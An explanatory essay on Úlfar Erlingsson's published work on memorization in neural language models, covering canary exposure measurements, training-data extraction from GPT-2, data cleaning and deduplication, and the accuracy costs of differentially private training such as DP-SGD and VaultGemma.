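# Úlfar Erlingsson on defending neural networks against memorization

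## Erlingsson's published record and the problem of memorization

Úlfar Erlingsson is a computer scientist who works on security and privacy. He co-wrote two of the papers showing that neural language models, the programs behind text completion and chatbots, can memorize pieces of their training text word for word, and that an outsider can sometimes recover those pieces just by querying the model. This is a privacy problem because the training text may include private email or a web page with somebody's phone number.

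Between 2017 and 2020, Erlingsson and his co-authors developed three recommendations for dealing with memorization. Developers should remove sensitive text from the training data, but not assume they have found all of it. For sensitive data, they should train with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of results. They should also measure how much a model leaks before releasing it.

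Erlingsson has spent most of his career on security and privacy. The biography printed with his 2019 talk *TensorFlow Privacy* lists a doctorate from Cornell, a job as director of privacy protection at the genetics company deCODE, research at Microsoft, a post at Reykjavik University and a security startup. At Google he led computer security research, then moved to the Brain team to work on the privacy and security of deep learning. According to Dark Reading's profile *Úlfar Erlingsson*, he then managed privacy technology at Apple, the affiliation he gave on the 2020 paper about the language model GPT-2, and later became chief architect of Lacework, a cloud security company. His Google Research staff page, *Úlfar Erlingsson*, now lists his focus as cloud software security.

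### Who wrote what

Erlingsson shares most of this position with colleagues. The earliest text, *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017), is a short invited paper he wrote with Ian Goodfellow, Ilya Mironov and others. They judged two recent methods for protecting training data by the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had distilled for secure computer systems in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles because, they observed, nobody had a complete method for avoiding flaws. The later advice on memorization takes much the same approach.

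*The Secret Sharer* (2018), by Carlini, Liu and colleagues, provides the definitions and the test that the rest of the work relies on. It appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. Nicholas Carlini is the first of its five authors, and Erlingsson is the third.

Three texts from 2019 are closer to Erlingsson's own voice. *Introducing TensorFlow Privacy* (Radebaugh and Erlingsson, 2019) announced Google's open-source library for differentially private training. Only Erlingsson and Carey Radebaugh, a product manager, signed the post. In The Verge's article on the same launch, *Google is making it easier for AI developers to keep users’ data*, he discusses differential privacy and its drawbacks for language data in his own words. The talk that October was his alone. Its abstract begins with the difficulty of telling the general patterns a model has learned from what it has merely memorized,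 a distinction that can be crucial when the training data are sensitive.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released. The paper has twelve authors and includes a statement of who did what. Erlingsson was one of six who proposed the question and framed the threat model, and one of three who advised on the security goals. He also helped write and edit the paper, as did nearly all his coauthors. Others stated the definitions of memorization, wrote the attack code and checked the results by hand, so he deserves some credit for framing the problem but not for the attack. Carlini alone signed the blog post that brought the paper to a wider public, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020), and named Erlingsson among the collaborators at the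 end.

Erlingsson appears to have made no public statement about language models since 2021. In SADA's podcast *How to Jump into the Cloud Security Space* (2022), he talks for some forty minutes about cloud security and his reasons for leaving Apple without mentioning language models. His *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025) mentions AI models only as one of the tools attackers have. His position on memorization therefore dates from 2020 at the latest, and whether he would revise it for today's much larger models is unknown.

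### What a model retains

A language model assigns a probability to any string of text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. After "Mary had a little", a decent model of English puts a high probability on "lamb" and a low one on "the", common as "the" is. The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

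An email program that offers to finish a sentence uses the same kind of model to pick likely continuations. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model assigns a high probability to the training text as a whole. This requires some memorization that nobody objects to, such as retaining how words are spelled.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Erlingsson and his co-authors call memorization unintended when a trained model may reveal the presence of training data that is unrelated to the task and cannot make the model more accurate. An example is one person's card number, which doesn't help the model predict anyone else's sentences. The definition excludes spelling, which the model needs to learn for its task.

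The line is harder to draw with real text, because a rare detail may turn out to be useful. "The Secret Sharer" avoids this problem by planting random sequences, which are useless by construction, in the training data. For GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues instead counted the documents that contain a string. They call a string "k-eidetic memorized" if some prompt makes the model produce it and it occurs in at most k training examples. A private phone number that the model reproduces after it appeared on a single page has a k of 1, and is more worrying than a zip code that appears on thousands of pages and so has a large k.

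In the experiment that motivates *The Secret Sharer*, Erlingsson and his co-authors added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about 5 MB of financial news. They trained a character-by-character model with about 600,000 parameters on this text and stopped when its error on held-out text was lowest. When they gave the model the sentence up to and including "078-" and took the most likely next character at each step, it produced the rest of the number. When they repeated the experiment, the model completed the number whenever they supplied its first two to four digits.

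An attacker does need to know those few digits already. Training also runs over the data many times, so the model sees even a sentence that occurs only once in the text repeatedly. Neither caveat makes the leak much less serious for the number's owner. The paper adds that so small a model could not have learned 5 MB of text by rote. That argument is less decisive than it sounds, because the news text compresses to 1.7 MB, which is less than the 2.4 MB the parameters take up. The paper later returns to this gap with a smaller version of the model.

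### Who the attacker is

In both papers the attacker is an ordinary user, perhaps merely a curious one, who can send a great many queries through the model's normal interface and see the probabilities it assigns to text, but cannot inspect its parameters or other internals. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was available through this kind of black-box interface when the 2020 paper came out. A product that returns only finished text gives an attacker less information than in the papers.

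Erlingsson had also worked on defences against a stronger attacker. Google Research lists a 2017 paper he wrote with Nicolas Papernot and others on a training method whose privacy guarantees hold even if the attacker can look inside the finished model.

*The Secret Sharer* considers an attacker looking for a particular kind of secret, such as a card number in a known format, while *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* considers one who tries to extract whatever training text GPT-2 will reproduce. The second paper also counts it as a harm when a model repeats public information outside the context in which it was shared. GPT-2's training text came from the public web, so none of it was strictly secret. But a person who posts a phone number as the contact for a software project has shared it for that purpose, and a model could reproduce it in an unrelated conversation during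 ordinary use, without any attacker.

In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from a decade of leading conferences. They concluded that technical researchers give memorization outsized attention, while the most pressing privacy harms lie elsewhere. Their criticism concerns the field's priorities and doesn't dispute the experiments on memorization. It does show the limits of the threat model, which covers training text that leaks through a model's answers. Nothing in Erlingsson's position would prevent a company from mishandling its users' chat logs, for example.

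### Measuring memorization in bits

Getting a model to complete a social security number demonstrates memorization well but measures it poorly, because the model either produces the number or doesn't. Erlingsson and his co-authors wanted a score that would show memorization building up before the model could produce the number.

They start with a canary, a random sequence that the developer adds to the training data on purpose. In *The Secret Sharer* a typical one reads "The random number is 281265017", where the opening words are fixed and the nine digits come from a random draw. To see what the model has made of it, they compute its log-perplexity:

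log-perplexity(x₁ … xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁ … xₙ)

This is the number of bits needed to encode the string using the model's probabilities. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a lower figure means a more likely string.

Log-perplexity alone cannot serve as the score, because any reasonable model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a lower log-perplexity than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The fair comparison is between the canary and the other strings that the random draw could have produced. For nine random digits, there are a billion possible strings. The canary's rank is its position among all the possible strings when they are sorted by log-perplexity, lowest first.

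In the experiment, the canary ranked first at 14.63 bits. The runner-up, which differed from it in one digit, scored 18.56 bits. The gap of 3.93 bits means that the model gave the planted number about fifteen times the probability of the runner-up.

Exposure turns the rank into a score:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With a billion candidates, the first term is 29.9. A canary of rank 1 has an exposure of about 30 bits, the maximum, and one of rank 1,000 has about 20. A canary in the middle of the list, its average position if the model had retained nothing, has an exposure of 1, and the last canary has 0.

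The formula comes from counting guesses. Someone without the model who tries numbers at random needs half a billion guesses on average to find the canary. Someone with the model can try the candidates in order of likelihood and needs exactly as many guesses as the canary's rank. Exposure is the logarithm of the ratio of the first count to the second, apart from a constant of 1 that Erlingsson and his coauthors dropped to simplify the arithmetic. A canary at rank 1,000, for example, takes a thousand guesses with the model instead of half a billion. Ranking a billion strings is slow, so they estimate exposure instead.

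Exposure scores for different kinds of canary are not comparable, because the maximum depends on the number of candidates. A four-digit PIN reaches its maximum of 13.3 bits when it is the model's top candidate. A nine-digit number with the same score ranks about 100,000th, so it is far from being disclosed. "The Secret Sharer" defends this because giving away one secret out of a vast number does more damage than giving away one out of a few dozen. That is reasonable, but an exposure score is hard to interpret without knowing its maximum.

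A rank of 1 also doesn't mean that the secret will appear in someone's autocomplete. In the same experiment, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the canary began with 2, so a user who accepted the top suggestion at every step would have missed it. A user who already knew the opening digits, or a program that also explored less likely beginnings, could have had a better chance of finding it.

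### Why this is not overfitting

Erlingsson and his coauthors also used exposure to test the common assumption that models leak training data only when they overfit, meaning that they do much better on their training text than on new text. If that were right, a developer could largely prevent leaks by stopping training in time.

In *The Secret Sharer*, the model memorized the canary while it was still getting better at English, before it began to overfit. On a tenth of the news text, the canary's exposure had reached 3 after one pass through the data, which puts it in the top eighth of all candidates, and 8 after three passes. A second experiment used only a twentieth of the text so that the model would overfit quickly. Its error on new text was lowest at the tenth pass and rose from there. Exposure climbed steeply until that same pass, then leveled off, and was slightly lower by the fortieth.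 Erlingsson and his co-authors infer that unintended memorization seems to be a necessary part of training, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model and a small amount of news text.

GPT-2 is stronger evidence against the old assumption, though not for the claim of necessity. Its error on its training text was only about 10 percent lower than on new text, so by the usual standard it hardly overfitted, yet Carlini and colleagues extracted verbatim passages of that training text. Their explanation is that overfitting is an average over the whole dataset. Even when the average gap is small, the model can predict a few passages abnormally well, and these are the passages an attacker can recover.

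## Why cleaning the data and ordinary training fixes are not enough

If a standard remedy for overfitting also reduced memorization, it would give developers an easy defense. In *The Secret Sharer*, Erlingsson and his co-authors tested several of these remedies on their small model of financial news, each time with a canary in the training text.

### Training fixes

Early stopping means ending training when the error on held-out text stops falling. It fails because the canary's exposure peaks at that point, as the overfitting experiment showed. Stopping much sooner would lower the exposure but leave the model worse at English.

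Weight decay adds a penalty that pushes the model toward simpler solutions. On the full news text, the model was too small to overfit, so the penalty changed neither its error nor its memorization. On a twentieth of the text, where the model did overfit, weight decay lowered the error on new text but had no effect on exposure. This is probably the most telling of the tests, because weight decay reduced overfitting without reducing memorization.

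Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. Carlini and colleagues tested rates from 0 to 90 percent, training ten models at each rate on the same twentieth of the text. Between 0 and 20 percent, the models stayed accurate, but exposure did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Above 30 percent, the models got worse at their task. Ten models per rate may be too few to detect a modest effect, but a modest effect would do little to protect someone whose card number was in the training data.

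The fourth test, quantization, stores each parameter less precisely. The researchers rounded each of the trained model's 32-bit parameters to one of 256 values, which fit in 8 bits. The model's loss, its average error on held-out text, rose from 1.18 to 1.19, and the canary was still the top candidate and still extractable. The result also repairs the paper's earlier argument about capacity. At 8 bits the parameters take up about 0.6 MB, roughly a third of the size of the compressed news text, so the model cannot hold a copy of all of it, though a nine-digit number needs only 30 bits.

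Training with smaller batches did reduce memorization, with nearly the same final error. A batch is the set of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. In a model with 200 units, exposure averaged 9 with batches of 16 examples, compared with 27 with batches of 1,024. At an exposure of 9, an attacker would still need about two million guesses to find a nine-digit canary. But small batches make it hard to spread the work over many processors, and Carlini and colleagues warn that training this way can be prohibitively slow.

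### Removing secrets from the data

To keep a model from memorizing secrets, developers can remove them from the text before training. They can drop sentences that match a blocklist of sensitive patterns, or delete every number when the model only needs words. Erlingsson and his co-authors call sanitization a best practice that developers should apply at every opportunity, but they don't count it as an effective defense. "Black-listing is never a complete approach in security," they write. A blocklist catches only the formats its writer thought of, so it will miss a card number with a typo or an identity number in a format the developer has never seen.

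They also tried to find secrets without a list. They trained two models on separate parts of the data and dropped the sentences on which the models' log-perplexity disagreed. Ordinary English should have similar perplexity under both models, while a secret should have lower perplexity under the one that trained on it. The filter missed some secrets. It can also fail when a secret occurs twice, because each model may have trained on a copy and their scores would then agree. This failure matters because models memorize repeated text most readily. The paper gives the attempt two sentences and no figures, so the result is weak evidence against better filters of the same kind.

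Pattern matching remains the usual method for very large datasets, because tools that use a model to recognize personal data are too slow. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, built improved detectors for email addresses, IP addresses and US phone numbers, and ran them on the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens. By checking a sample of the matches by hand, they estimated that about 12.6 million of 16.4 million email matches were genuine, but only about 280,000 of 1.3 million matches for phone numbers without a country code. One source of false matches is 2147483647, a constant that appears in computer code and begins with 214, the area code for Dallas.

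A developer who deletes every match therefore loses a good deal of harmless text. The hand check covered only what the detectors had flagged, so nobody knows how many real addresses and phone numbers they missed. Those misses are more worrying than the lost text, and Erlingsson's argument is about them.

Subramani and colleagues then took the 483 genuine items from their sample and gave Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6 percent of the items exactly, including nearly a fifth of the email addresses. The smallest model completed 2.7 percent. These rates overstate what a casual user would find, because an outsider will seldom have the exact text that precedes a stranger's address. They are still high enough to support the recommendation to filter training data aggressively, which agrees with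 the first half of Erlingsson's advice.

### The people left in the data

Removing some records also changes the risk for the rest. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on a standard set of 50,000 pictures. They ranked the pictures by how reliably an attacker could tell from a model's behaviour that a picture had been in its training data (membership inference). Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and trained again.

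Before the removal, the attack detected 1.5 percent of the training pictures when set to raise a false alarm once in 10,000 tries. The researchers expected this to fall to 0.1 percent if the remaining pictures kept their old level of risk, but it fell only to 0.6 percent. They ruled out statistical noise, the smaller dataset, duplicate pictures and the model's limited capacity as explanations. Their experiments suggest that some pictures had been unremarkable only in comparison with more extreme ones, and became the new outliers once those were removed.

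Membership inference on pictures differs from extracting text, but Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in language models in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company mail, into Wikipedia text and trained the largest GPT-2 further on it. Each address occurred exactly once, yet the model still produced some of them. When the researchers removed certain people's addresses and retrained the model, other people's addresses became extractable.

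They also found that adding personal data increased leakage of other personal data by as much as 7.5 times. The case against filtering is therefore weaker than the onion result alone suggests. Removing most addresses from a dataset should help the people whose addresses the filter missed, even if a few of them end up worse off.

Part of the reason is that addresses share fragments, such as a common first name. Borkar and colleagues counted 177 addresses that the model did not reproduce when it first trained on them, but did after later training on other text. When they removed text with overlapping names from the later training, the model reproduced only 10 of the 177. An audit of one person's risk is therefore valid only until the training data change, and a company that honours one customer's deletion request could expose another customer.

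### GPT-2 and repeated text

Deduplication doesn't require anyone to recognize a secret. GPT-2 was a fair test of its simplest form, because OpenAI had already removed duplicate pages from the 40 GB of web text used to train it. Erlingsson and his co-authors generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and inspected 1,800 that it seemed most likely to have memorized. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 of these contained verbatim training text. Much of it was harmless, such as news headlines and software licenses, but 16 passages gave the contact details of private individuals. The true number of memorized passages is certainly higher, since the researchers didn't inspect the remaining samples.

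Removing duplicate pages does not remove text repeated within a page. Carlini and colleagues found a page in the training data that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. Of the links they studied, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every one that occurred 33 or more times on that page, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest model, given the same prompt, reproduced none of the links.

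The paper describes 33 as a small number of repetitions, but training went over the data about twelve times, so the model processed such a link about 400 times. The researchers also extracted an 87-character random string that occurred only ten times, all on one page, so fewer than 33 repetitions is not necessarily safe.

Erlingsson and his co-authors therefore advise developers to remove repeats within documents as well as between them, or to limit how much any single source contributes. They also advise choosing sources with care, since many of the personal details came from sites known for hosting sensitive material. Pastebin, a site where people post blocks of text, was the twelfth most common domain in GPT-2's training data. They call these steps a first line of defense because, they argue, some private data will always slip through.

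### How far deduplication goes

Later evidence suggests that deduplication helps more than this cautious wording implies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models reproduce a passage that occurs ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. A few heavily repeated passages therefore account for much of what an attacker recovers, so removing the repeats has a disproportionate effect.

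They tested this on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on a large web dataset and the other on the same dataset without its long repeated passages. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced about 1.43 million distinct, possibly overlapping 400-character stretches of training text. The second reproduced about 68,000, roughly a twentieth as many. Earlier work had found that this kind of deduplication doesn't make a model worse at predicting text.

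Still, 68,000 is a lot of leaked text, and the remaining leaks are easy to spot. The best membership test scored 0.87 on the deduplicated model and 0.88 on the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A low average over random output also doesn't help a person whose address occurs once and leaks anyway, as in the Enron experiment.

Repeated passes over the data can also increase memorization. In one of the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the amount of training text it reproduced, whether or not that text had duplicates. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compares versions of Pythia trained on the original and deduplicated data and finds only slightly less memorization in the deduplicated versions. Those versions were trained for one and a half passes over their data, which may have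 offset part of the benefit of deduplication.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a duplicate. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token canaries together with altered copies of them. They worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same memorization. In the four models they tested, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for at least 0.6 of an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19 of one.

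Altered copies, such as form letters that differ only in the name at the top, are common. In SlimPajama, a public dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 that differ from it by about a tenth. A tool that looks for exact repeats will miss all the altered copies.

Shilov and colleagues found that memorization depends mostly on overlap in wording and that shared meaning adds little. If that held generally, a developer could catch most of the duplicates that matter with a looser text match. However, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) find in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates in training. The two results may not conflict, since Shilov's models were small, with roughly one to three billion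 parameters. But they suggest that finding every duplicate gets harder as models improve.

Deduplication is still worthwhile. Kandpal and colleagues argue that developers need it even when they train with differential privacy, because limiting the effect of one record doesn't prevent the effects of many copies from adding up.

### Filtering what the model produces

A company can also try to filter memorized text out of a model's output. Erlingsson and his co-authors suggested in 2020 that applications built on a language model could do this, provided they could reliably detect memorized content. Exact copies are the easiest to detect, at least for a company that can search the training data.

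According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model can still leak memorized information in a slightly different form even when a filter blocks every verbatim copy. For personal data the alteration hardly matters, because a phone number with different punctuation still reaches the same person. A filter also works only while the company controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads a published model, as people could with GPT-2, can run it without the filter.

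## Training with differential privacy and what it costs

Filters and deduplication work only on text that a developer or a tool can find. Differential privacy limits what a model can retain from any single record, whatever its contents, so nobody has to identify the secrets first. Of the defenses Carlini and colleagues tested in *The Secret Sharer*, only differential privacy eliminated memorization completely, and it made the model less accurate.

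### The guarantee

Let D be a set of training records, and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. A randomized training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy compares how likely each model is with and without a given record in the data, and epsilon limits the ratio. At an epsilon of 1, one record can make a model at most about 2.7 times as likely, and at an epsilon of 5, about 150 times. Delta is a small allowance for cases that exceed this limit. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* points out that this allowance leaves open the possibility that training plainly reveals one or a few records. Developers therefore usually set delta below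 one divided by the number of records.

Suppose D contains someone's nine-digit identity number once and D′ does not contain it. A model trained on D′ has no information about the number, so an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it. The definition limits how much better the attacker can do with the model trained on D. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a billion, the attacker's chance is at most about four in a billion. This holds for any attack, even by someone who can inspect the model's parameters.

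The guaranteed protection weakens quickly as epsilon grows. At an epsilon of 5.26, the attacker's chance of success could be as high as one in five million, which is still low. Above an epsilon of about 21, the formula's upper limit on that chance reaches 100%, so the owner of the number has no guaranteed protection.

### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the error on that batch. It then moves the parameters a small step that way and repeats. A secret enters the model through the gradients of the examples that contain it, and DP-SGD limits their effect at each step:

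1. Draw a batch at random from the training data.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C: clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise scaled to C, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the parameters with the result.

A program called a privacy accountant then calculates the epsilon for the whole run from the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps.

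If the noise is about as large as the longest gradient that clipping allows, it hides the contribution of any one example. Patterns that many examples share, such as grammar, add up across the batch and stand out from the noise. Larger batches make them stand out more, but in *The Secret Sharer*, smaller batches were the only ordinary training change that reduced memorization.

Computing a gradient for every example is also slow. The 2019 implementation took 10 to 100 times as long as standard training. In their post announcing TensorFlow Privacy, Radebaugh and Erlingsson say that developers can often keep their existing model and make only simple code changes. But developers must also choose three new settings that control the gradients, and Radebaugh and Erlingsson say that choosing them "can be an art."

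Erlingsson also co-developed an alternative called PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the sensitive data and then trains a "student" model only on their noisy votes about other examples. The 2017 note assessed both methods. It compared DP-SGD to open-heart surgery because DP-SGD alters the core of the learning algorithm. It described PATE as easier for non-experts to understand, though neither method was simple.

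### The price of a guarantee

To test DP-SGD, Carlini and colleagues trained their small model on financial news at several values of epsilon, with one canary in the training text each time. The percentages below compare each model's loss with that of the model trained without differential privacy.

| Epsilon | Test loss | Increase in loss | Canary's exposure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 1.17 | – | 31.0 |
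| 1 billion | 1.26 | 8% | 2.8 |
| 200 million | 1.32 | 13% | 3.2 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 15% | 2.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 21% | 1.8 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 36% | 2.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 44% | 1.1 |

The paper stresses that the best private model had a loss only 10 percent higher than the ordinary one. But that model had an epsilon of a billion, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. The paper gives 1 as the typical epsilon for a strong guarantee, and near that value the loss rose by 36 to 44 percent. The researchers did not tune their training settings, so tuning might have made the increase smaller.

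Clipping and a small amount of noise reduced the canary's exposure from 31 bits, enough to extract it, to about 3 bits. At that exposure, an attacker looking for a nine-digit number would need more than a hundred million guesses. The remaining differences in exposure show no clear pattern and are probably due to chance.

A developer could therefore stop this particular leak with an 8 percent increase in loss, while a strong guarantee against every attack raised loss by roughly five times as much. The option with the smaller increase works only if the test caught what a real attacker would find.

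### Are the lost sentences worth keeping?

Radebaugh and Erlingsson argued that such averages overstate the damage. They trained two models on the same financial news and reported a perplexity of 1.13 for the ordinary model and 1.19 for the private one, a difference of about 5 percent. Both models gave high scores to over 98 percent of the training sequences. The post doesn't include the private model's epsilon, so the difference in perplexity may again be small because the privacy guarantee was weak.

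They then looked at the sentences that only the ordinary model scored highly. One was a long string of unrelated words, one was partly in Polish, and a third read "my god and i know i am correct and innocent." They picked these examples by hand, but said that a full inspection showed such sentences generally lay outside the normal language of financial news. They concluded that the private model might be hardly any worse on the sentences "we care about."

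That is plausible for financial news, where failing to learn a string of unrelated words does no harm. In other data, a rare example may be the only one from which the model can learn to handle a legitimate but unusual case. A few months after the post, Feldman developed this concern into a theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019).

His theory concerns classifiers, which assign labels to examples. Photographs labelled "bird" include many species and poses, a few common and many rare. In a dataset of n photographs, some kinds will appear only once. If such a kind makes up about one in n of all bird pictures, more of them will probably turn up later, and memorizing the single example will help the model label them. If the picture is a one-off, memorizing it doesn't help. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the model must memorize both to get close to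 the best possible accuracy.

Feldman also estimated how much accuracy a learner loses by not memorizing. He assumed 50,000 kinds of example, with frequencies that fall off as word frequencies do, and a dataset of 50,000 examples. About 17 percent of the examples in the dataset would be the only one of their kind. A learner that failed to fit these would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which was about 15 percent for a task with ten labels.

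Some of the evidence that inspired the theory came from a paper Erlingsson co-wrote, *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019), which scored images by how typical they were. One measure was the strongest privacy guarantee a model could have and still classify the image correctly. The images that private models got wrong were outliers or unusual examples, including oddly written but genuine digits. The paper's methods also identified "uncommon submodes," small groups of legitimate but unusual examples that a private model risks failing to learn.

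Feldman's theory explains why a model may need to memorize the label of an unusual bird, but it doesn't show that a language model needs to memorize a phone number. Brown, Bun and colleagues went further in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021). They proved that for some kinds of data, a learner must retain information about whole examples, even irrelevant details, to be close to optimal. Their result applies to particular mathematical problems, so it doesn't establish that the same is true of ordinary text. But it weakens the assumption in *The Secret Sharer* that a model can always forget a useless detail without losing accuracy.

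### Who bears the cost

Rare examples often come from particular groups of people. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used a standard set of handwritten digits to show how differential privacy can reduce accuracy on rare examples. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. An ordinary model still recognized 97 percent of 8s and 99 percent of 2s. A model trained with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 6.23, recognized 98 percent of 2s but only 77 percent of 8s.

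Clipping and noise, the two parts of DP-SGD, both lowered accuracy on the 8s. A batch of 256 examples held only two or three 8s, and early in training their gradients were about four times as long as those of the common digits. Clipping therefore shortened them the most, and the noise then drowned out much of what was left. With clipping alone, the model still reached 93 percent accuracy on 8s.

Their tests on people's data gave similar results. When 500 of 30,000 training photographs showed darker-skinned faces, private training reduced gender-classification accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones. It also reduced accuracy more on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets, although the researchers had made that task easier by adding a telltale emoji to most tweets.

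In a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, private training hurt users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, made little difference to those with larger ones, and helped those with very small ones. The private model tended to predict the most popular words. Because those words account for most correct predictions, its overall accuracy barely fell. The 98 percent agreement in the TensorFlow Privacy post could hide the same kind of loss.

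Later theory supports the objection. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved in a simplified setting that DP-SGD's error is much larger on rare groups than on the data as a whole.

Erlingsson's claims also became more cautious. In the abstract of his October 2019 talk, he called differential privacy a gold standard but said it makes learning less sensitive to outliers, in ways "likely to slightly reduce utility." A year later, he and his co-authors wrote in their work on GPT-2 that private training typically prevents models from capturing the long tail of the data, and counted this as a harm.

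### What counts as one record

Another difficulty, raised by the work on GPT-2, is deciding what to treat as a record, since differential privacy protects one record at a time. Protecting everything one person wrote would make sense, but text collected from the web is not reliably labeled by author. A developer could protect each web page instead, but someone's name and phone number may appear on several pages. Erlingsson and his co-authors concluded that it was unclear how to apply differential privacy to web data in a principled and effective way.

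If a detail occurs in k records, the epsilon that covers it can be as much as k times the epsilon for a single record. For example, if a phone number appears on ten pages and the epsilon for each page is 2, the number's effective epsilon can be as high as 20. In the earlier example, that would let an attacker's chance rise from one in a billion to nearly one in two.

*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) describes two main ways to protect all of a person's data when the developer knows who wrote each text. One is to limit how many texts each person contributes and strengthen the ordinary guarantee to cover that many. The other is to change DP-SGD so that it samples people instead of texts, averages each person's gradients and clips the average. Neither method helps with anonymous web pages or with a secret that appears in several people's messages.

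### Private training at scale

The 2020 paper also called for new methods that could train models with billions of parameters without sacrificing accuracy or training time. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the largest privately trained models still had hundreds of millions of parameters. They trained models of up to 778 million parameters with different amounts of noise to work out how best to use a given amount of computing. The best private model was usually at most a tenth the size of the best ordinary one and needed much larger batches. Beyond a certain point, extra computing barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger epsilon.

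Google used these results to build VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. When Google released it in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an epsilon of at most 2, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit of privacy. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, on 2,048 of Google's specialized chips.

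VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is far stronger than the nominal guarantees that came with small losses of accuracy in 2019, but its own loss of accuracy is large. It answered 11 percent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39 percent and Gemma 3 scored 61 percent. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6 percent on TriviaQA and 48 percent on HellaSwag. Gemma 3 had different training data, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Even so, VaultGemma's developers compare it with ordinary models from about five years earlier.

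The especially poor result on general knowledge fits the objection about rare cases. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked what share of their claims the real articles supported. On scientific topics, VaultGemma scored 40 percent and Gemma 2, a larger model trained on the same mix of data, scored 50 percent. GPT-2 scored 39 percent, even though its training data predated the articles. VaultGemma had therefore gained little from training data that probably included the articles, and it made false statements where it lacked knowledge. This is worse for readers than the harmless forgetting of odd sentences that the 2019 post described.

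Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a model must see a fact to learn it, using invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. Without added noise, GPT-2 learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes over the data. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At an epsilon of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that occurred 60 times per pass. The test was harsh because the dataset was small and differential privacy works best with large ones.

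VaultGemma doesn't solve the problem of choosing a record either. Its developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately, so a short document could have an effective epsilon of 14. In *VaultGemma*, the post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model essentially does not learn a fact found in a single sequence but can generally supply one found in many. They add that protecting each user would be better where developers can match data to users.

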